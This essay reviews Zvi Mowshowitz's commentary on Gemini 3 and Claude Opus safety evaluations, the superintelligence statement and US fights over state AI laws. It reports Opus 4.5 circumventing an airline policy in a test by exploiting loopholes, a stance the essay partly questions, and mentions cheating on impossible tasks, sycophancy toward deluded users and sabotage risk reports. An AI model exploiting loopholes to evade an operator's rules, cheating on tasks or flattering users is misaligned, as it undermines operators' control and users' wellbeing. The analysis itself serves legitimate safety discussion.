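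He was also suspicious of a change in how Google judged biological and chemical risks. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for these risks. Google then revised its framework to focus on likely real-world harm, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the revised threshold. The change is less troubling because Google kept its precautions in place anyway. But a company that revises its threshold just as its models reach it should show its evidence, and Google published mostly summaries.

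Mowshowitz assumed that Google would have shared the numbers if they looked good. Google might have other reasons to withhold results about weapons, since the details could help an attacker, but those reasons don't apply to the frequency of manipulation. He did not change his mind after Google's next model. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, he complained that Google had again run its safety tests and published only a quick summary.

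### How Opus treats its users

Mowshowitz was much happier with Opus 4.5, and he defended it over a test it had officially failed. The test, τ²-bench, has a model act as a customer service agent. In one scenario, an airline's policy barred changes to basic economy bookings, and a model had to refuse such changes to pass. Opus wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning when a simulated customer needed to travel after a death in the family. It found two ways around the rule. It could cancel the booking and make a new one, or upgrade the passenger to a cabin that allowed changes and then change the flight.

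Mowshowitz called this behavior aligned unless someone had told the model to follow the spirit of the rules. He said he would expect a human agent to do the same, and that human agents had done so for him. He argued that if the airline doesn't like it, it should fix the rule.

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) is more cautious. It praises the model's helpfulness but acknowledges a gap between the letter and the spirit of its instructions. Anthropic found that the behavior stopped when the policy stated that the airline wanted to prevent every way of making a change. The company also corrected the test, partly to deal with such loopholes, and Opus's score rose from 70.1 to 87.8 percent. The cheaper Sonnet 4.5, which had scored about the same on the original test, rose only to 77.4 percent.

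The fix supports Mowshowitz, since it shows that Opus follows a clear instruction. But his argument is strongest when the rule is petty and the customer is sympathetic. The airline had plainly wanted to prevent these changes, and a company cannot foresee every loophole in its policies. He also reported that Opus was most willing to cheat on impossible tasks, and that telling it not to cheat helped little on those tasks.

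Opus did badly on another test that he took seriously. Anthropic collected real conversations in which Claude models had flattered users who seemed out of touch with reality, such as people with grandiose beliefs about their own scientific discoveries. It then had newer models write the next reply. Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10 percent of the time, compared with 16.5 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 37 percent for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic explained that it had trained Haiku to push back, which sometimes made it harsh, and had adjusted Opus's training to make it less harsh.

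Anthropic chose these conversations because earlier models had failed in them, so the 10 percent understates how well Opus usually behaves. Opus scored very well in new conversations. Mowshowitz still worried about long ones, because some of the users most at risk will seek this kind of validation. He thought Anthropic needed to teach models to disagree without being harsh. The result is also better evidence of sycophancy than most of what he had on Gemini, though Anthropic did not publish a Gemini score.

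The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ranked both models in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Gemini came first on the center's tests of ability with text and images, and Opus averaged second. Opus was the safest model on the center's index of risky behavior, scoring 33.6 out of 100, where lower is better, and Gemini came ninth. The index averages six tests, including ones for overconfidence and for giving false answers under pressure, which are close to the faults Mowshowitz described. But it isn't fully independent support for his view of Gemini, because he had already relied on a similar comparison from Dan Hendrycks, the center's director.

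### Tests that no longer ruled out danger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to check its models for dangerous abilities, which even a well-behaved model can have. For Opus 4.5, the two thresholds that mattered were the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic and the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons program. Anthropic decided that Opus had reached neither and released it under ASL-3.

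Anthropic had decided that any score below 0.6 on a set of AI research tasks would rule out the ability to replace a researcher. Opus scored 0.604, so the test no longer rules out that ability, but it doesn't prove that Opus has it.

In a biology test, Anthropic asked experts with PhD-level training to write out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Those with access to Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. The earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had reached 1.32 and 1.82. Anthropic had said beforehand that a ratio above 2 would be an important sign of growing ability, and Mowshowitz noted that the margin of error now included 2. The experts with Opus 4.5 made an average of 5.8 critical errors out of a possible 18, and even one would probably make a protocol fail. Anthropic's second warning sign was fewer than 4.5 such errors.

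Because the research tasks were no longer decisive, Anthropic relied on a survey of 18 employees, mostly recruited from the heaviest users of its coding tool. Each spent more than two hours testing Opus on their own work. None thought it could fully replace a junior researcher, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats. Mowshowitz accepted their answer because they were in a good position to know, but he quoted a commenter, Peter Wildeford, who called the reliance on expert opinion "a concerning shift from benchmarks to vibes". Mowshowitz wanted better and harder tests, and thought Anthropic should say in advance if a survey would decide the matter.

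Anthropic published a standard for the survey. It would rule out the ability if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below 3x. The median was 2x, but the mean was 3.2x, which would have been above the threshold. Anthropic called the survey new and expected to change the standard. The card does not show when Anthropic chose the thresholds.

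Mowshowitz also disliked that the decision rested with Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. They weigh all the evidence, and even a test meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold does not bind them. He wanted more people to have a veto.

Mowshowitz's account of the results contains two errors, neither of which affects his argument. He reported that Opus fell just short of the human baseline on the easy version of a forecasting task and beat it on the hard version. The reverse is true, because the task measures error and a lower score is better. In his discussion of research automation, he also quoted Wildeford citing Anthropic's admission that a conclusion was "less clear" than it would like, but Anthropic wrote that about biological and other weapons.

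Anthropic mainly replied that its tests measure short, well-defined tasks, while a researcher's job requires weeks of independent work, communication and judgment. It expected that models would soon solve every short task that experts can but still be unable to do the job. Anthropic would then have to rely more on expert opinion, as it already did in biology. It also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Its policy required such a report only for models that crossed the research threshold, so the promise made it less important to determine whether a model had done so.

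Anthropic had already published a report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner and colleagues found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic was confident that it could make at least as strong a case for Opus 4.5, but did not write one. Mowshowitz would have preferred that Anthropic write it, to avoid getting into the habit of assuming it could.

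The reply is convincing on research automation, where Anthropic agreed to take the main extra precaution before it had to. It is less convincing on biology. Anthropic admitted it had a limited understanding of what a state weapons program would need, and promised further work on tests and safeguards.

Earlier in 2025, Mowshowitz had pushed back his estimate of when highly advanced AI would arrive. After Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5 he partly reversed that change, though he gave no dates. He gently criticized the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, for waiting to update until the nonprofit METR published the new model's result on its well-known measure of how long a task AI can complete. He thought the forecasters' caution was understandable but strictly speaking an error, because users' reports were already evidence.

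### Opus 4.6 and the risk reports of 2026

Mowshowitz's worry grew with the next model. In *Claude Opus 4.6: System Card Part 2* (2026), published in February, he again agreed with the decision to release under ASL-3, but wrote that Anthropic's process was "breaking down". The score on the research tasks had risen slightly to 0.6124. Anthropic acknowledged that most of its automated tests for research ability no longer provided useful evidence, and that its case was weaker than for any previous model. In a new biology trial, participants with access to the model did about twice as well as those without it, but experts judged none of the plans likely to succeed. Anthropic still described its account of the biological threat as preliminary, which Mowshowitz called "flat out unacceptable".

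The decision on research automation now rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. At first, three thought Opus 4.6 could probably replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the tools around it, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It recorded the result as 0 of 16. Mowshowitz wondered whether the five had simply realized that Anthropic did not want them to say yes.

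Anthropic had a reason to ask, since several of the five had given answers that seemed inconsistent. But the account mentions no similar check on the other eleven, and checking only the unwelcome answers tends to skew the result in the company's favor. Mowshowitz also asked how many yes answers would have made a difference. The standard in the Opus 4.5 card required at least half, so the original five would not have been enough. He also objected to asking employees whether they thought it more than 50 percent likely that the model had crossed the threshold. If they see even a 10 percent chance, he argued, the company has not ruled it out.

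Anthropic kept its promise to write sabotage reports. It produced one for Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version. In August 2026 Anthropic published a broader risk report, in which it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it said the evidence could still support "very low". Mowshowitz's post on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, has a section on a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

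## The superintelligence statement and the fight over state AI laws

Google and Anthropic decided for themselves whether their new models were safe to release. Mowshowitz also wrote that quarter about who else should have a say. In October he signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence. In December he attacked the Trump administration's attempt to stop states from regulating AI, though he expected most of it to fail. That forecast now looks about half right. The administration has been slow to carry out its plan, but Colorado has repealed the one state law the president singled out.

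### The call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025, the day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement is a single sentence with a short preamble. Its signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

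The signers are an unusual mix that includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's account of the launch, also reported a national poll in which 64 percent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, since some of the 95 percent may have had no opinion or wanted only modest regulation.

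In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, published two days after the launch, Mowshowitz compared the text with two earlier ones. In March 2023 the same institute had asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He did not sign that letter but was glad it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, because critics have used it ever since to mock anyone who warns about future AI, as if all such people wanted an immediate pause. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but asked for no particular policy. He signed that one, as did Sam Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

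He thinks the new one falls between the two. He reads it narrowly, as saying that nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence under present conditions, while ordinary AI development could continue. He pointed out that the statement's loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own account a reasonable version of the ban would change little in that time. He signed mainly to create common knowledge, so that people who oppose a rush to superintelligence would learn how many others do too.

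Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that it sounds agreeable only because it is vague, and that any actual policy "would not feel nice to sign". He warned that enforcing a ban worldwide would take a global organization with essentially unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, a current White House adviser, agreed and called it a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz replied that they were offering only two choices, a dangerous world authority or superintelligence as soon as someone can build it. He said the second did not sound nice to sign either. He did not believe those were the only choices, but he did not describe another.

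He sided with Tegmark on vagueness. Tegmark argued that people were right to demand a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that restrictions on child labor are far easier to enforce, which Mowshowitz accepted but doubted was relevant. It does seem relevant, because an inspector can see a child in a factory, while nobody may be able to tell in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence. If regulators can't tell, they will have to stop work much earlier than his narrow reading suggests, or risk being too late. The institute has added to the confusion. Superintelligence must beat all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks" in the preamble, but only on "most" in Hardin's account, a much lower bar.

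Ball also said he would have kept quiet about a statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to this statement's conditions because he did not see how research could continue until someone had proved the technology safe. Mowshowitz suspected that Ball would have objected anyway. Mowshowitz does not think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, only reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The statement requires a consensus, not a proof, so he could sign it without contradicting himself, but it does not specify how much risk scientists should accept.

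The call is still a petition in late 2026. It had about 32,000 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it and now has at least 71,390. In July 2026 the *AI 2027* forecasters made a related proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

### From the Senate vote to the executive order

Krishnan was also involved in the fight over state laws, in which many Republicans opposed the administration. House Republicans had proposed the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected almost unanimously in July 2025. According to EPIC, a privacy group, 40 attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators from both parties opposed the moratorium. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported it.

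In the autumn, Republican leaders in the House looked for a way to put preemption into the annual defense bill, but they gave up in early December. By then the White House had drafted an executive order as an alternative. The draft leaked on November 19, and the news site Transformer was the first to post it, according to Broadband Breakfast (2025). President Trump signed the final version on December 11, and Krishnan said that Trump gave him the signing pen.

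Mowshowitz found the final order slightly milder than the draft. The draft had criticized SB 53, the California safety law he welcomed, but the final order names only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he too thought "rather terrible". Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who had fought the moratorium, called the changes a win because the technology companies did not get "total AI amnesty". Mowshowitz was less impressed, writing that someone who plans to steal your lunch money and takes only some of it has still stolen your lunch money.

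### How the order works

The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. States with laws on that list would lose access to some federal broadband money. Other agencies were to consider whether they could withhold discretionary grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its AI laws while it received the money.

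Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. He asked two advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

None of this overrides a state law by itself. Federal law displaces state law when Congress passes a statute or an agency makes a rule under powers that Congress gave it, and an order to the president's own staff is neither. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasted the order with the Airline Deregulation Act, which Congress passed. The broadband blog POTs and PANs' *New BEAD* was therefore wrong to say, the day after the signing, that the order gave the federal government sole authority to regulate AI. A state AI law stays in force until a court blocks it or the state gives in.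 The order lets the task force sue over any AI law that it considers inconsistent with federal policy, without the Commerce Department referral that the JD Supra article lists as a necessary first step.

The administration is using broadband money to pressure states to give in on AI laws. Congress set aside $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places that lack it. In 2025 the administration changed the rules to favor cheaper projects, which left more than $21 billion that states would not need for construction. Under the original law, states were to spend such leftovers on related work, such as training and equipment. According to a legal analysis cited by POTs and PANs, states have a strong argument that neither the president nor an agency can override Congress's intentions for the money. The administration argues that laws restricting AI reduce demand for the internet and so make the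 new networks less valuable. The same reasoning could justify punishing a state for regulating any popular online service. Many of the largest sums were due to go to states that vote Republican, including about $2 billion for Texas.

Mowshowitz considered the threat to withhold money "de facto preemption", and he was annoyed that supporters called the order preemption when they praised it but denied that it was when they defended it. One of those supporters, Neil Chilson, argued that the order did not threaten state laws that protect children, because it exempts them. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock replied that the exemption covers only the proposed federal law, not the lawsuits or the grants, and the text of the order confirms this.

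### The case for one national rule

In the order, Trump complained of "50 discordant" state standards. Compliance is hardest for small companies, which cannot afford lawyers in every state. A developer that sells one model nationwide will often find it easiest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so a legislature in Sacramento or Denver can set policy for people who cannot vote for its members. Congress has power over interstate commerce partly to prevent this kind of conflict, and Trump argued that some state AI laws go beyond what the Constitution allows.

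He also argued that Colorado's law might force models to give false answers. A company whose accurate lending model approves one group less often than another might have to distort its predictions to avoid liability. Trump also described a race "with adversaries for supremacy", and supporters usually mean China when they talk about adversaries. If the leading country gains a lasting military or economic advantage, even a modest delay could do serious harm.

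The argument about small companies has some force against Colorado's law, which covered businesses that use AI to make decisions about loans, school admissions and jobs, but less against the rules on catastrophic risk that Mowshowitz supports. He noted that the requirements critics call too burdensome for small developers would not apply to them. The point about China is harder to judge because nobody has measured how much state laws slow the leading laboratories. The administration also applied it inconsistently. In the same post, Mowshowitz criticized its decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which would help Chinese developers much more directly than a disclosure law in California.

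The other arguments support a single federal standard, and many people who worry about AI would accept a good one. But Trump told his officials to attack state laws immediately, "until such a national standard exists". Whether that was reasonable depends largely on what the standard would contain.

### An offer of nothing

Mowshowitz thought it would contain nothing, and that "minimally burdensome" was a polite way of saying so. He said David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had written the order, and recalled him arguing that existing law already protected everything that mattered. If Sacks believed that, he had little reason to write new protections.

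The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published its own proposal the same week. It would bar states from regulating AI except by enforcing existing law and handling some local matters. In return, the federal government would test models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI products. Developers would have to disclose facts such as who built a model, when they released it and which languages it supports. The firm also wanted public money for research, worker training and a new institute that would give companies access to data and computing resources. Mowshowitz summed up the offer as "nothing, except also give us money".

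Mowshowitz exaggerated in calling the offer "nothing", because parental consent and federal testing would be real requirements. But he had a point about catastrophic risk. The firm did not say what the government should do if a test found a dangerous ability, only that it should manage risks "based on evidence", which he took to mean after the harm. And a list of supported languages would not help anyone judge whether a model is safe. Will Rinehart, a policy analyst, assured him that the firm had made the proposal in good faith. Mowshowitz replied that in that case either the firm thought nothing was a fair offer, or it did not understand why anyone was worried.

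He was less clear about who wanted the order. He agreed with a Wall Street Journal columnist that it was obviously a victory for Big Tech, but wrote shortly afterwards that Big Tech did not want this win and that he had seen no sign of support from Google, OpenAI or Meta. He did identify a16z as an active backer. The firm was also involved in elections. Leading the Future, a political group he associates with a16z, had vowed to defeat Alex Bores over his attempts to regulate AI, including his New York safety bill, the RAISE Act. Mowshowitz was pleased that the attacks brought Bores more attention. On the other side, the Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules in February 2026.

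### What the order achieved

A week after the signing, Mowshowitz wrote that the two sides might meet in court "or it may amount to little". He also predicted that most parts of the order would fail legally and that it would mostly "quietly do nothing". He thought it would be quite bad if the administration did manage to bully states with the broadband money.

| Part of the order | Deadline | Result |
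|---|---|---|
| Task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Attorney general created it on January 9 |
| Commerce Department's list of onerous laws | March 11 | Not public by April 24 |
| Conditions on broadband money | March 11 | States still waiting for full guidance on September 30 |
| FTC statement on deceptive practices | March 11 | Draft open for comment until July 31 |
| FCC proceeding on a national standard | 90 days after Commerce's list | Could not fall due before the list appeared |
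| Proposed law for Congress | None | Four-page framework in March |

The attorney general met the first deadline with a memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the agencies missed the next three. The FTC later proposed to take action against companies that secretly distort their models' answers, for example to promote an ideology, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). A group of State Attorneys General (2026) objected that the commission had misunderstood both the technology and the law, and argued that state and federal rules can coexist.

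The broadband money has not yet worked as the threat Trump intended. In March, NTIA, the agency in charge, postponed its guidance to review comments (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In September it let states use some of the money for more construction but said further guidance was not coming soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). By the end of that month, senators were pressing it for answers (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). The delay affects states whether or not they regulate AI, so it gives them little reason to repeal anything. Still, a state that wants its share has to guess which laws the administration will call onerous, and that may discourage it from passing new ones.

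Colorado is the best evidence against Mowshowitz's forecast. Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9 to block the state's law, which was due to take effect on June 30. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on April 24. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Three days later, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the parties' request, according to LawFuel. The legislature then quickly passed a replacement, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on May 14.

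The administration had therefore got rid of its main target in five months without a ruling on whether the law was constitutional. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributed the repeal to complaints from the federal government and industry. But it is hard to say how much the order contributed. Legislators were already trying to amend and delay the law before the suit, according to the law firm Proskauer, and the governor had long been sympathetic to preemption. The Justice Department did not mention the new task force when it announced its intervention, and it did not immediately answer when Axios asked whether the case was part of the work Trump had ordered (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The department could probably have joined xAI's suit without the order.

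Colorado also still regulates AI. Its new law imposes transparency and documentation requirements on companies when automated tools materially influence important decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it.

In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. A federal judge was considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The law has little to do with ideological bias in models, so the case suggests the department is willing to challenge a wider range of state laws than Trump's example of Colorado implied. Axios reported that the White House has also called legislators in Republican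 states to seek changes to AI bills it dislikes. These calls need no executive order and leave little public record, so the number of court cases probably understates the pressure on states.

His prediction about the federal framework was right about the White House but not about Congress. Axios described the four-page document the White House published in March as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. But in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, the bill would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported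 that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Senate negotiators went further in September. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would also override state AI laws, but it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. In December 2025, Mowshowitz had good reason to think nobody in Washington was offering this kind of trade. The power to block a model would also be closer to what he and the other signers asked for in October than anything in Trump's order, although they want to stop developers from building a superintelligence in the first place.
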